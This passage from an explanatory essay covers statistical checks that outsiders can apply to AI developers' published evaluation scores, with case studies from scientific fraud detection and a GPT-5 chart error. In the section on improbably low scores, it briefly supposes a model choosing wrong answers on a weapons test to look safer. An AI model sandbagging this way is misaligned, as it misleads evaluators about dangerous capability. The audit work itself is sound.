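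For example, suppose each group in an experiment has 15 people and the true standard deviation is 25. The standard deviation measured in a group will typically be off by nearly 5. Three groups will have measured standard deviations within one point of each other in only about one experiment in 80. The chance of this happening in three independent experiments is about one in 500,000.

In AI testing, the closest equivalent is a set of repeated runs. The usual formula for the variance of a pass rate is p(1 − p)/n, so with 200 questions and a score of 80%, scores should typically differ from the average by 2.8 points. But the formula assumes new questions each time, whereas developers usually repeat a test on the same ones. A question that the model passes with probability q adds q(1 − q) to the variance, which is nothing at all if the model always passes or always fails. Averaged over the questions,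 the variance between runs is

(p(1 − p) − V) / n

where V is the variance of the pass rates from question to question. The more the questions differ in difficulty, the less the runs vary.

If the model always passes 155 of the 200 questions, always fails 35, and passes the other ten half the time, its average is still 80%, but its runs typically differ from that average by only 0.8 points. Ten runs would all fall within half a point of 80% about 1.5% of the time, far more often than if each run used a fresh set of questions. A model set to give the same answer every time would score exactly the same in every run. An auditor who applied Simonsohn's reasoning with the standard formula to such scores would accuse an honest developer.

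Scores can also be similar across languages without error or inflation. If a developer translated one set of prompts into seven languages, the seven scores should agree more closely than scores from seven separate samples, because they share the chance variation from which prompts were selected. Standard deviations of graded ratings can also be similar across models because every model answered the same questions.

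Too much variation is a better warning sign, because independent attempts at fixed questions should not vary more than the standard formula predicts. For the 200-question test, the formula predicts a standard deviation of at most 2.8 points, and the probability that five runs would have one of 6 or more is about 0.1%. Even then, the cause may be technical. When Epoch AI ran the same models through different hosting companies, some companies returned empty or cut-off answers, and others rejected requests because of limits on traffic. Epoch AI counted these as failures in this experiment, which lowered some scores substantially. Similar server faults in one of a developer's runs could also cause too much variation.

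### The best of several runs

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants of a model and reports the highest score. Each score is the true score plus luck. The chance that one variant's luck is below z standard errors is Φ(z), the area under the bell curve to the left of z, so the chance that all N are below z is Φ(z)^N. For ten variants, that chance is one half when Φ(z) is 0.5^(1/10), or 0.933, which corresponds to z = 1.5. So half the time, the highest of the ten scores exceeds the true score by at least 1.5 standard errors. The average excess is slightly larger, at 1.54 standard errors.

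Variants tested on the same questions usually do well or badly together, which reduces the gain. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, each score's luck consists of a shared part, with variance r × s², and a separate part, with variance (1 − r) × s². Choosing the best variant does nothing to the shared part. The expected gain is therefore

a × s × √(1 − r)

where a is the gain for independent scores, in standard errors. The table gives the result for different numbers of variants.

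| Variants tested | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 1.12 | 0.71 |

On a 200-question test with a true score of 80%, the best score from ten independent variants would exceed the true score by about 4.4 points. If the variants' scores had a correlation of 0.75, the excess would be 2.2 points, still more than many of the leads that developers advertise. On a test of dangerous capability, a developer that wanted to look safe could report the lowest score, which would understate the true score by the same amount.

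A single reported score doesn't show whether the developer selected it from several variants, so the formula can't detect this selection. Readers can use the formula to correct for selection that the developer discloses, or to work out how much of a lead selection could explain. Companies do try many variants, as Meta did on a chatbot leaderboard before it released Llama 4. This can be reasonable, because if one variant really is better, much of its lead is real. A developer can remove the bias by choosing the variant on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

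### Tests that need random groups or many p-values

The British anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a check for randomised medical trials. Such trials assign patients to groups by lot, and their papers usually start with a table of each group's average age, weight and so on before treatment. Since only chance separates the groups at that point, the averages should be neither too different nor too similar. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, describe the procedure:

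1. For each characteristic, recalculate the p-value for the difference between the groups from the averages, standard deviations and group sizes. Carlisle uses two or three methods for this.
2. Subtract each p-value from 1, so that values near 0 mean very similar groups, and keep the result closest to 0.5.
3. Convert the results for all characteristics to z-scores (positions on the bell curve), add them up and divide by the square root of their number.
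4. Convert the total back to a probability. In properly randomised trials, every value from 0 to 1 should be equally likely.

Suppose the second step gives values of 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20 for five characteristics. None is remarkable alone, but the combined value is 0.0026, so groups this similar should occur in about one trial in 400.

The calculation assumes that the characteristics are unrelated, which is rarely true. Older people tend to have more work experience, for example. If every pair in the example had a correlation of 0.4, the combined value would be 0.04, which is hardly suspicious. Klang and Olsson applied the method to 568 trials and counted values within 0.05 of either end as extreme. Chance alone would give about 57 such trials, and they found 149. In 32 of those, the researchers may simply have confused standard deviations with standard errors. If all the characteristics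 in each trial had a correlation of 0.8, the method would flag 9.2% of trials, fewer than the 10% expected by chance, although Klang and Olsson consider correlations that high unlikely.

Carlisle's method rarely applies to system cards, because developers compare models on the same questions and so have no random groups to check. Human uplift trials are a partial exception, because they randomly assign people to two groups. If the developer published each group's average age, years of laboratory experience and score on an entry test, an outsider could check whether the groups looked random. A difference in experience between the groups could create a false uplift or hide a real one.

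The check would still be weak for a single small trial. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (Bolland, Avenell and Grey, 2025) suggests that a reliable verdict probably needs considerably more than five p-values. Counts, such as the number of people with a doctorate, are a further problem because they allow only a few different p-values in small groups. In one trial with 30 participants, the combined p-value was 0.996 with one standard test and 0.92 with another. The method can also miss strange data. Ten p-values between 0.45 and 0.55 would be very unlikely in an honest trial, but they combine to about 0.5, which looks ideal.

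Other checks test for selective reporting in a large collection of p-values. Simonsohn and two colleagues devised the *p-curve*, which uses only the significant results, those with p below 0.05. If there is no real effect, all p-values are equally likely, so a fifth of the significant ones should be below 0.01. If the effects are real and each study has an 80% chance of detecting its effect, about 74% should be below 0.01 and only 3% between 0.04 and 0.05. A cluster of results just under 0.05 therefore suggests that researchers tried different analyses until one gave a significant result.

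A study's power is its chance of finding a significant result. The *z-curve* estimates the average power of a set of studies by converting their p-values to z-scores and fitting a mixture of bell curves to the significant ones. It then uses that average to estimate how many nonsignificant results are missing. The *excess-significance test* uses each study's estimated power to calculate how many significant results to expect, then compares that with the number reported. If ten studies each had a 50% chance of a significant result, about five should find one, and the chance that all ten would is one in 1,024.

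These methods need many independent significance tests, while system cards mostly report percentages. An outsider could calculate p-values by comparing each score with the previous model's. These comparisons would not be independent, because they would share models and often questions. Newer models are also usually much better at most tasks, so the p-curve would show no sign of a problem even if the developer had inflated several scores. An uplift trial does include significance tests, but usually only a few.

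Bunching near a threshold is easier to look for. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards above a certain score. If nobody adjusted the results, those within a point of the threshold should split roughly evenly between the two sides. Nine or more of 12 would then fall below the threshold by chance 7% of the time, and all 12 about once in 4,000 times. Collecting even 12 such results would take many system cards with published thresholds. Bunching can also have an innocent cause, because engineers often improve a filter until it meets its target and then stop. If the target is to catch 95% of harmful requests, honest engineers will report many scores just above 95%.

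Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers in many collections that span several orders of magnitude, such as populations or company accounts. A number in such a collection starts with the digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Invented numbers often don't follow this pattern, but genuine safety scores don't either, because they can't exceed 100% and good ones cluster in the nineties. Anthropic's scores of 94.67% and 99.53%, for example, both start with 9, as expected for a model that seldom helps with harmful requests. The law might suit unbounded quantities such as token counts or costs, but a system card seldom lists enough of them to test. Last digits can also mislead, because with 250 attempts every percentage reported to one decimal place ends in an even digit.

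### Scores above the ceiling of the answer key

Errors in a benchmark's answer key offer a check that suits AI much better. If the key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 90%. A higher score means the model gave some of the same wrong answers as the key. Ho, Denain and colleagues note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that such errors can make scores level off below 100%.

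Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If every error made the grader reject correct answers, a model could score at most 57% by answering correctly. Epoch AI rescales scores so that the highest possible score becomes 100%, which would turn a raw 50% into about 88%. A model with a raw score of 70% would have matched the answer key on at least 13 of every 43 faulty problems.

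Contamination is the worrying explanation for a score above the ceiling set by errors in the answer key, since a model that had memorised the key would reproduce its mistakes. But a model may also make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, especially when a problem has a tempting wrong answer. Some faults don't create a ceiling, because a misprinted problem may still lead most solvers to the intended answer. On multiple-choice tests, a model that doesn't know the right answer can also guess the one the key wrongly marks as correct.

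The ceiling is often uncertain. If reviewers check 50 randomly chosen questions and find five wrong answer keys, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 22%. The ceiling could then be anywhere from 78% to 97%, so a score of 92% would not prove error or inflation. The estimate can also be biased if the questions are not chosen at random. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, covered tasks that o3 had not consistently solved. Faulty tasks are probably more common among those, so applying their error rate to the whole benchmark would set the ceiling too low.

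This check works for tests of dangerous knowledge, which usually have an answer key, but not for most refusal tests. If a harmless request were included by mistake in a set of harmful ones, the model could answer it helpfully and still pass, because the answer would do no harm.

A score can also be improbably low. Guessing on a test with four options per question should get about 25% right, and the chance of getting 30 or fewer right out of 200 this way is less than one in a thousand. A model that scores this low on a test of weapons knowledge might be able to answer correctly but be choosing wrong answers, which would make it look safer than it is. More likely, it refused many questions or gave answers in the wrong format, and the grader counted those responses as wrong.

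A trivial strategy can score surprisingly high on some benchmarks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, which asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on F1, the benchmark's headline metric. Five of 21 models scored lower than that, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. An outsider should work out what a trivial strategy would score before deciding that a result is impressive or suspicious.

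### Scores out of line with a model's other results

A model that does well on one difficult test usually does well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. An outsider can therefore predict a model's score on one test from its other results and check whether the reported score is too far from the prediction.

Epoch AI's capability index provides a formula for the prediction. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

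1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from published scores, without using release dates or computing power. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score about 72%.

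Real scores scatter around the prediction. Epoch AI's formula for the standard deviation is

2σ × √(m(1 − m))

where m is the expected score and σ is the amount of noise in that benchmark. Before looking at the data, Epoch AI assumes that σ is around 0.1 for a typical benchmark. This is a starting guess rather than a measured error. If it were right for ARC-AGI, the standard deviation at 72% would be 9 points, and a reported score of 95% would be 2.5 standard deviations too high. But capability is also an estimate. If its standard error were two index points, the combined uncertainty would be about 12 points, and the same score would be only 1.8 standard deviations too high.

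Measured errors are similarly large. Ho and colleagues compared the predictions of an earlier version of the model with real scores. The model explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Even at 81%, typical errors are about 44% of the original spread, so if AI models' scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 20 points, the predictions would typically be off by nearly 9. The researchers had fitted the model to these same scores, so its predictions of new ones would probably be worse.

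Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a more flexible predictor called BenchPress from the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, but an interval that includes the true score 90% of the time must be about 27 points wide, so a score 10 points above the prediction would not stand out as inflated.

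Some of the reported errors are also too low. In a test on newly released models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos revealed a few scores, predicted the rest, and counted the revealed ones as perfect predictions. The median error for Grok 3 Beta was 0.5 points with ten scores revealed, but that model had only 21 scores in total. Ten of the 21 errors were therefore zero by definition, and the median was roughly the smallest of the real ones. The zeros distort the results less for GPT-5, which had 67 scores. Its median error was 14 points with one score revealed, 4.7 with five and 4.2 with ten.

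*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests another method on the BenchPress data. Even with up to 15 scores known, the method's error was about 0.9 standard deviations of the benchmark scores. This error measure gives extra weight to large misses, the ones that would cause false alarms.

An outsider who uses such a method should first remove the suspicious score, because including it would raise the estimate of the model's capability and make the score look less improbable. The remaining scores may not narrow the estimate much if they are close to 100%. In a toy version of the index, *a benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on one hard mathematics benchmark would determine a model's capability to within 0.75 index points, while a score of 95% would determine it only to within 4 points.

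The method can detect only scores that are inflated more than usual. Many of the scores it uses come from developers, so if every company inflates its results by five points, the predictions will also be five points too high. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) covers 5,371 scores that developers reported on 148 benchmarks, but only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. Developers may also leave out their bad results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this problem and says the index includes Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards to reduce it.

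A surprising score can also reflect real specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photo was taken. Google's models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench. The companies had probably concentrated on different skills. Similarly, a model could score surprisingly low on a weapons test because its developer had removed the relevant material from the training data.

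Test setups can produce even larger gaps. Epoch AI reports that changing only the software around the model moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its model's score on a customer-service test differed by 23 points between two ways of connecting to the model. The index uses each model's highest score across settings, so an honestly reported score from a low-effort run may look too low by comparison.

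Prediction is least useful for the safety scores that matter most here. The index covers 59 benchmarks, including two hacking tests, ExploitBench and Cybench, but most of the others measure general ability. When Wang and colleagues ran three safety benchmarks for AI agents on the same 18 models, the rankings differed greatly, with a median correlation between benchmarks of only 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B was the best of the 18 at avoiding harmful tasks but the worst at recognising harmless records as safe, so neither score would have helped an outsider predict the other.

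Safety tests that measure the same behaviour agree more closely. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' general knowledge, scores on the harmful-task benchmark had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test. With 19 models, the interval around that estimate ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so even this relationship is too uncertain to use for judging a single reported score.

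### How many false alarms to expect

A long system card can contain hundreds of figures. An outsider who tests 300 correct figures and flags every result with a probability below 1% will flag about three by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%.

The flags may mislead even when some figures are wrong. Suppose six of the 300 figures are wrong and the check catches half of them. The outsider will flag three wrong figures and about three correct ones, with no way to tell them apart. Figures in the same card often share questions or runs, so false alarms can also come in groups that look like a pattern.

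The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 300 tests, a 1% threshold becomes 0.0033%. This prevents nearly all false alarms, but it also misses many real errors. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with k/300 of the threshold, and flags every result up to the last one at or below its limit. For example, if the tenth-smallest probability is at most 0.033%, the first ten figures are all flagged. When the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flags to at most 1%.

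Zeng and Papailiopoulos used this procedure to study what makes scores hard to predict. Of their 32 tests, 17 had probabilities below 1%, and all 17 remained significant after the correction. An outsider can do the same with a system card, but has to count every check, including those that found nothing. Someone who publishes only the most striking of 20 checks is selecting results in the same way as a developer who reports only its best run.

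Wang and colleagues came close to publishing such a pattern. Among their first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

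## How these checks have performed in science

Researchers have run these checks on thousands of published papers, but they can rarely tell how many of their flags were right because they usually don't have the underlying data. In a few surveys they obtained the data or repeated the work, and those surveys are the best guide to what a flag on a system card would mean.

### Averages and p-values in psychology

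Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. They dropped 189, mostly for having no suitable whole-number data or samples too large for the test. Of the remaining 71, 36 had at least one impossible average and 16 had several. In 15 of the 36, the most likely explanation was a typing or copying slip that hardly affected the conclusions.

Brown and Heathers then asked for the data behind the 21 articles with more serious problems, and were able to check nine. All nine contained reporting errors, and eight had errors of the kind GRIM detects. The causes were mostly mundane. In at least six articles, the researchers had given a wrong sample size or hadn't mentioned that some answers were missing. In one, a spreadsheet formula used the wrong cells and treated the average and standard deviation of one group as two extra members of the other. Brown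 and Heathers also found that they had mistakenly flagged averages on a scale that combined several questions, which the article had correctly explained.

The data confirmed GRIM's result for all nine articles that Brown and Heathers could check, but they never got usable data for the other 12, and people who had invented their data would have been unlikely to send it. Brown and Heathers also didn't request data for articles that passed the test, so nobody knows how many errors GRIM missed.

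Statcheck has a longer record. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran it on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. About half of the articles with significance tests had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic, and one in eight had a mismatch that may have changed a conclusion. The rates per p-value are lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*. If developers made serious mistakes at the 1.4% rate, a system card with 300 figures would contain about four.

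Serious mismatches were more common among results reported as significant. These errors tend to favor researchers, but the pattern may arise only because researchers check disappointing results more carefully. Error rates also differ between fields and journals. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* found at least one error in 63% of articles overall, but in only 24% of those in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found at least one error in 39% of articles.

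Critics object that many of statcheck's flags are wrong. Researchers sometimes adjust a p-value on purpose, for instance because they ran many tests, and the program then reports a mismatch. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, argued that the program was unreliable. A 2017 postscript added figures from a validation exercise by statcheck's developers, which covered 1,120 tests. The program correctly flagged 29 errors, raised 19 false alarms and missed an estimated 27 errors. It failed to recognise 435 of the tests, which may account for many of the misses.

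The 19 false alarms were less than 2% of the correct tests, but errors were so rare that there were still two false alarms for every three correctly flagged errors. Careful users therefore check each flag by hand, as in *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020). The dispute continues, judging by the title of *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024).

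### Classifier scores in medicine

Fazekas and Kovács worked in fields where the test data were public, which gave them an advantage over the psychologists. Programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina are tested on a standard set of 20 images, so anyone can count the pixels. The eye fills a disc in the middle of each rectangular image. The area outside the disc makes up about 30% of the pixels and contains no vessels, so even a poor program labels it correctly. If a program labels 95% of the pixels inside the disc correctly, counting the outside area as well raises its accuracy to 0.7 × 95 + 30, or 96.5%, and lowers its error rate from 5% to 3.5%.

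Researchers seldom specified which pixels they counted. Fazekas and Kovács tested the scores in 100 papers against both ways of counting, and about 30% of the scores fitted neither. Those scores could come from typos, a third way of counting or something worse, and the test can't show which. Each of the other scores fitted exactly one way, which showed that researchers had been ranking programs by scores that weren't comparable. Fazekas and Kovács could then correct for the difference and rank the programs again.

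Their second case is the prediction of premature birth from the electrical activity of the uterus. Only 38 of the 300 recordings in the public dataset come from premature births, and several research groups reported almost perfect predictions. When one outcome is rare, researchers often add synthetic examples of it, generated from the real ones. This is legitimate in the training data. But if they add the examples before separating the training data from the test data, the test data will contain records that closely resemble ones the program has learned from, which is a form of contamination.

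Researchers at Ghent University reimplemented the methods of 11 such papers. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020), they concluded that this mistake was behind the near-perfect scores. Fazekas and Kovács took one of the 11 and looked for the same mistake by arithmetic alone. Its authors had reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a sensitivity of 91.39% and a specificity of 97.33%. The formula for the share of positive items, applied to these scores, gives

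(94.47 − 97.33) / (91.39 − 97.33) = 48%

Premature births make up 13% of the real recordings. According to the paper, synthetic examples increased the number of premature births to 244. With 262 normal births, the premature share would then be 48%.

This falls just short of proof, because the authors had averaged their scores over five parts of the data without describing how they divided it. Fazekas and Kovács therefore listed all 918 ways to divide the real recordings, and none could produce the reported scores. With the synthetic examples included there were 2.6 million ways, and on its 962nd attempt the program found one that could produce them. The arithmetic agreed with the reimplementation and took a small fraction of the labour. Fazekas and Kovács knew what the Ghent team had found, however, so the test wasn't blind. The arithmetic also couldn't show what an honest test would have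 scored, and someone had to run the methods again to find that out.

They also tried the check on the ten most cited papers from a survey of programs that classify skin lesions, where nobody had suggested a problem. Three papers weren't suitable for the test. Of the other seven, two had no inconsistencies, three had a few that might be typos, and two had serious ones. One of those two reported an accuracy higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity, which is impossible. The other mentioned using an unusual weighted average, and its numbers were consistent under that definition. They were still misleading to anyone who compared them with ordinary scores, as later papers did.

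### Carlisle's survey of 5,087 trials

John Carlisle's test of randomised groups became known through the case of Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist whose results many colleagues thought too clean. In 2012 Carlisle showed that the patterns in Fujii's trials were very unlikely to have arisen by chance. Fujii's university fired him that year, and journals have since retracted 183 of his papers, according to Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials*.

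Fujii was already under suspicion, so his case shows little about how the test performs on ordinary papers. Carlisle's *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017) applied it to 5,087 trials published in eight medical journals between 2000 and 2015. By chance, 10% of trials should fall within 0.05 of either end of the scale. Among the 72 trials that journals had already retracted, 43% were that extreme. Among the rest, 763 trials (15.2%) were, a modest excess over chance.

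A stricter threshold of one in 10,000 should have flagged about one trial by chance. It flagged 90, so something other than chance was at work in nearly all of them. But it caught only eight of the 72 retracted trials, and seven of those eight were Fujii's, whose retractions Carlisle's earlier work had helped to bring about. (Journals retract trials for other reasons too, such as a lack of ethical approval, which no check of this kind could detect.)

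Journals retracted or corrected relatively few of the 90 flagged trials. Twelve of the trials were from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and nine were from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each of these journals had retracted one when Retraction Watch (2017) covered the survey. By July 2019, Scientific American had counted at least ten retractions and six corrections among the 90.

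One of the trials was a famous study of the Mediterranean diet, whose data had a probability below one in 10²¹ of arising by chance. The researchers had made a mistake in how they randomised participants. They removed the affected data and republished the paper with similar conclusions, and nobody suggested fraud. So a tiny probability can rule out chance without making misconduct more likely than a mistake.

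### What the raw data added

Carlisle is also an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, so he could see raw data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) examines all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements, the medical equivalent of item-level results. He found false data in 67 of these trials (44%), but in only six of the 373 without a spreadsheet (2%). He counted wrong calculations as false data, along with copied or impossible values, so these figures include honest mistakes. He judged that 43 trials were so badly affected that a journal would have had to retract them, and called these "zombies".

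The gap between 44% and 2% overstates the effect of access, because Carlisle didn't choose the 153 trials at random. Until March 2019, he requested spreadsheets only when something already looked wrong. He got 16 this way, and eight contained false data. From then on, the journal routinely requested them for trials from the countries that submitted the most, where false data may have been more common.

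Comparing the same countries before and after the change is fairer. The table counts the trials in which Carlisle found false data.

| Country | Before March 2019 | After March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4 of 47 | 23 of 49 |
| South Korea | 2 of 61 | 5 of 26 |
| India | 1 of 27 | 7 of 17 |
| Egypt | 5 of 25 | 7 of 7 |
| Japan | 0 of 19 | 2 of 16 |
| Turkey | 0 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Iran | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
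| All seven | 12 of 184 | 50 of 126 |

Carlisle had spreadsheets for 13 of the 184 earlier trials and 108 of the 126 later ones. The share with detected false data rose from 7% to 40%, roughly sixfold. This is much less than the original gap implies but still a large effect, though some of it may reflect Carlisle's growing experience or a more determined search. (Carlisle's full table by country adds up to 75 trials with false data, while his text gives 73. Even this paper contains an inconsistency, and it makes no difference to the conclusion.)

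Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, looked again at 209 trials from the later period, when suspicion was no longer the main reason for requesting patient data. They counted 35 with problems serious enough for retraction, and none of these was among the 71 trials for which the journal lacked patient data. So the gap between trials with and without patient data remains when the early requests are excluded. But this isn't an independent test, because Bramley and colleagues relied on Carlisle's verdicts, and most of the 71 trials came from countries whose trials he had examined less closely. They also looked for warning signs that don't require patient data. All 35 trials came from single centres, but so did nearly all the sound ones. The 35 also tended to have fewer authors, but no feature reliably separated the two groups.

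Carlisle's own baseline test would have missed most of the false data, because 61 of the 73 affected trials had an unremarkable combined p-value. He did identify three zombie trials without a spreadsheet of the patient data. One reported 32 counts, each out of 100 patients, and all were even, which would happen by chance about once in four billion times. A group of 50 misreported as 100 would also give only even counts, so this pattern alone didn't prove that the data were invented. In another, 21 of 23 p-values were wrong, and the third had copied data and graphs from a published paper.

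Carlisle could check much more with the spreadsheets. In one, a sequence of numbers repeated within a column, and the researchers said a medical student had made up the data. In another, which had 536 rows, he saw copied blocks only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. He had to compare files side by side to discover that three trials by the same researchers shared some patients, with details such as age changed.

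Even so, Carlisle missed things. He noticed the repeated sequence only at the paper's fourth revision, and the journal had already published the trial with the copied blocks. Ioannidis (2020), in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, points out that Carlisle caught the clumsy cases and a more skilful fabricator would have produced a clean spreadsheet. A shared file is also a final version that may have been edited many times. The same would be true of item-level results that an AI developer prepared for an auditor. Ioannidis adds that nobody else classified the trials independently, so we don't know how often a second expert would have agreed.

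### The risk of false accusations

Carlisle didn't say what caused the anomalies in his 2017 survey, but two other anaesthetists referred to "miscreants" in an accompanying editorial and predicted that more researchers would be confronted. The editor of *Anesthesiology*, which had published 12 of the flagged trials, called the survey "ethically questionable" and a disservice to the trials' authors. He and a statistician argued that the method raises false alarms and isn't a valid way to detect fabrication. In 2019 the journal nevertheless corrected one of the 12 trials because many of its p-values were wrong. Its authors had lost the original data and couldn't recalculate the p-values.

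The critics are right that a trial can fail the test for many innocent reasons. *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* (Levayer, Chew and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of the test to 167 trials of spine treatments. Five trials had suspiciously similar groups, where chance would produce about two. In one of the five, the researchers had balanced the groups within each country, which makes them more alike by design. Another was the 30-person trial whose combined p-value depends on the choice of test. Levayer and colleagues left out averages because some journals round them to whole numbers. With 200 patients in each group and a standard deviation in age of ten years, two randomized groups would have the same rounded average age more than a third of the time.

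People who invent data often make the groups in a trial too similar. Of the 568 trials that Klang and Olsson tested, 104 had groups that were too different and only 45 had groups that were too similar. Faulty randomisation or misreported figures therefore seem more likely than invention to explain most of that excess.

Levayer and colleagues concluded that readers could generally assume the spine trials were genuine. Bolland and colleagues reanalysed the same dataset and disagreed. They could not reproduce a third of the reported p-values with any standard test they tried, and one trial listed nine smokers and 38 non-smokers among 43 patients. Levayer and colleagues may have introduced some of these errors when copying the figures, but Bolland and colleagues still thought it was too early to reassure readers. They argued that published figures can reveal errors and impossible or improbable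 data, but only an investigation can establish the cause, so they objected to concluding either that there was fraud or that there was none.

Finding an error does little to identify the worst papers. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, which Bolland and colleagues cite, found factual or mathematical discrepancies in 42 of 50 retracted trials and 24 of 50 unretracted ones. If one trial in 100 deserved retraction, finding a discrepancy in a trial would raise the probability that it deserved retraction from 1% to only about 1.7%.

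Leaving suspicious work alone can also do harm. The World Health Organization had strongly recommended extra oxygen during and after surgery, partly because of trials by the Italian surgeon Mario Schietroma. After another anaesthetist noticed suspicious similarities in his raw data, journals retracted five of his papers and the organisation weakened its advice. Schietroma attributed the similarities to deliberate selection of matching patients. Readers needed to know the trials were unreliable, whatever the reason. Someone who finds an impossible number in a system card can likewise publish the calculation and ask the developer to explain the number, without alleging anything about motives.

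### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Statcheck could process a quarter of a million p-values because psychologists report them in a fixed format, together with the numbers needed to recalculate them. System cards have no such format, and readers have to search for denominators that may not be there. GRIM needs small samples, which many AI evaluations don't have.

The retina and premature-birth checks worked because outsiders knew what was in the test data. Outsiders also know what is in public benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, but they seldom know what is in safety tests, because a published set of harmful requests could help attackers and would soon end up in training data. Developers could still publish the number of requests of each kind, which is all the classifier check requires.

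Carlisle's test depends on randomly assigned groups, which AI developers have only in human uplift trials. Carlisle writes that even with such groups, it usually takes several trials by the same people to show that their baseline data are wrong. AI developers are more promising subjects in this respect, because a large company may publish several system cards a year, often with new scores for its older models. Outsiders can compare these scores across cards, but they will have little to compare if the developer keeps changing its tests.

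The biggest difference between science and AI safety evaluation is that scientists sometimes have to show their data to someone. When researchers asked for the data behind 394 published psychology papers, they received it for 38%, according to *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*. When the journal *Anaesthesia* asked 68 research teams for patient data while it was still deciding whether to publish their papers, 59 (87%) supplied it, according to Bramley (2024) in *Ask, and it shall be given you*. Bramley didn't check the values in the files, but the request alone led six teams to report that they had found errors in their own papers. AI developers publish their own system cards, so no editor can hold one back until the raw results arrive.

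## Cases in which outsiders found wrong or inflated AI scores

Outsiders have caught several wrong or inflated AI scores, one of them on the day it was published. Most of the well-known cases concern a model's abilities rather than its safety. The main exception is a chart OpenAI showed when it launched GPT-5.

### GPT-5's deception chart

In its GPT-5 launch livestream on August 7, 2025, OpenAI showed a chart comparing how often GPT-5 and the older o3 deceived users about coding work. GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% and o3's was labeled 47.4%, but GPT-5's bar was shorter. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out the mismatch the same day.

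Either the label or the bar had to be wrong, but the mismatch alone wasn't enough to tell which. In another chart from the livestream, the labels were right, but OpenAI had drawn the bar for o3's 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified exactly as high as the bar for GPT-4o's 30.8%. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* noted that in the deception chart, o3's bar was roughly three times as high as GPT-5's. If o3's label was right, GPT-5's rate should have been about 16%. The same slide also showed results from a test with missing images, where the bars for 9% and 86.7% were in proportion. A wrong label was therefore more likely than a wrong bar.

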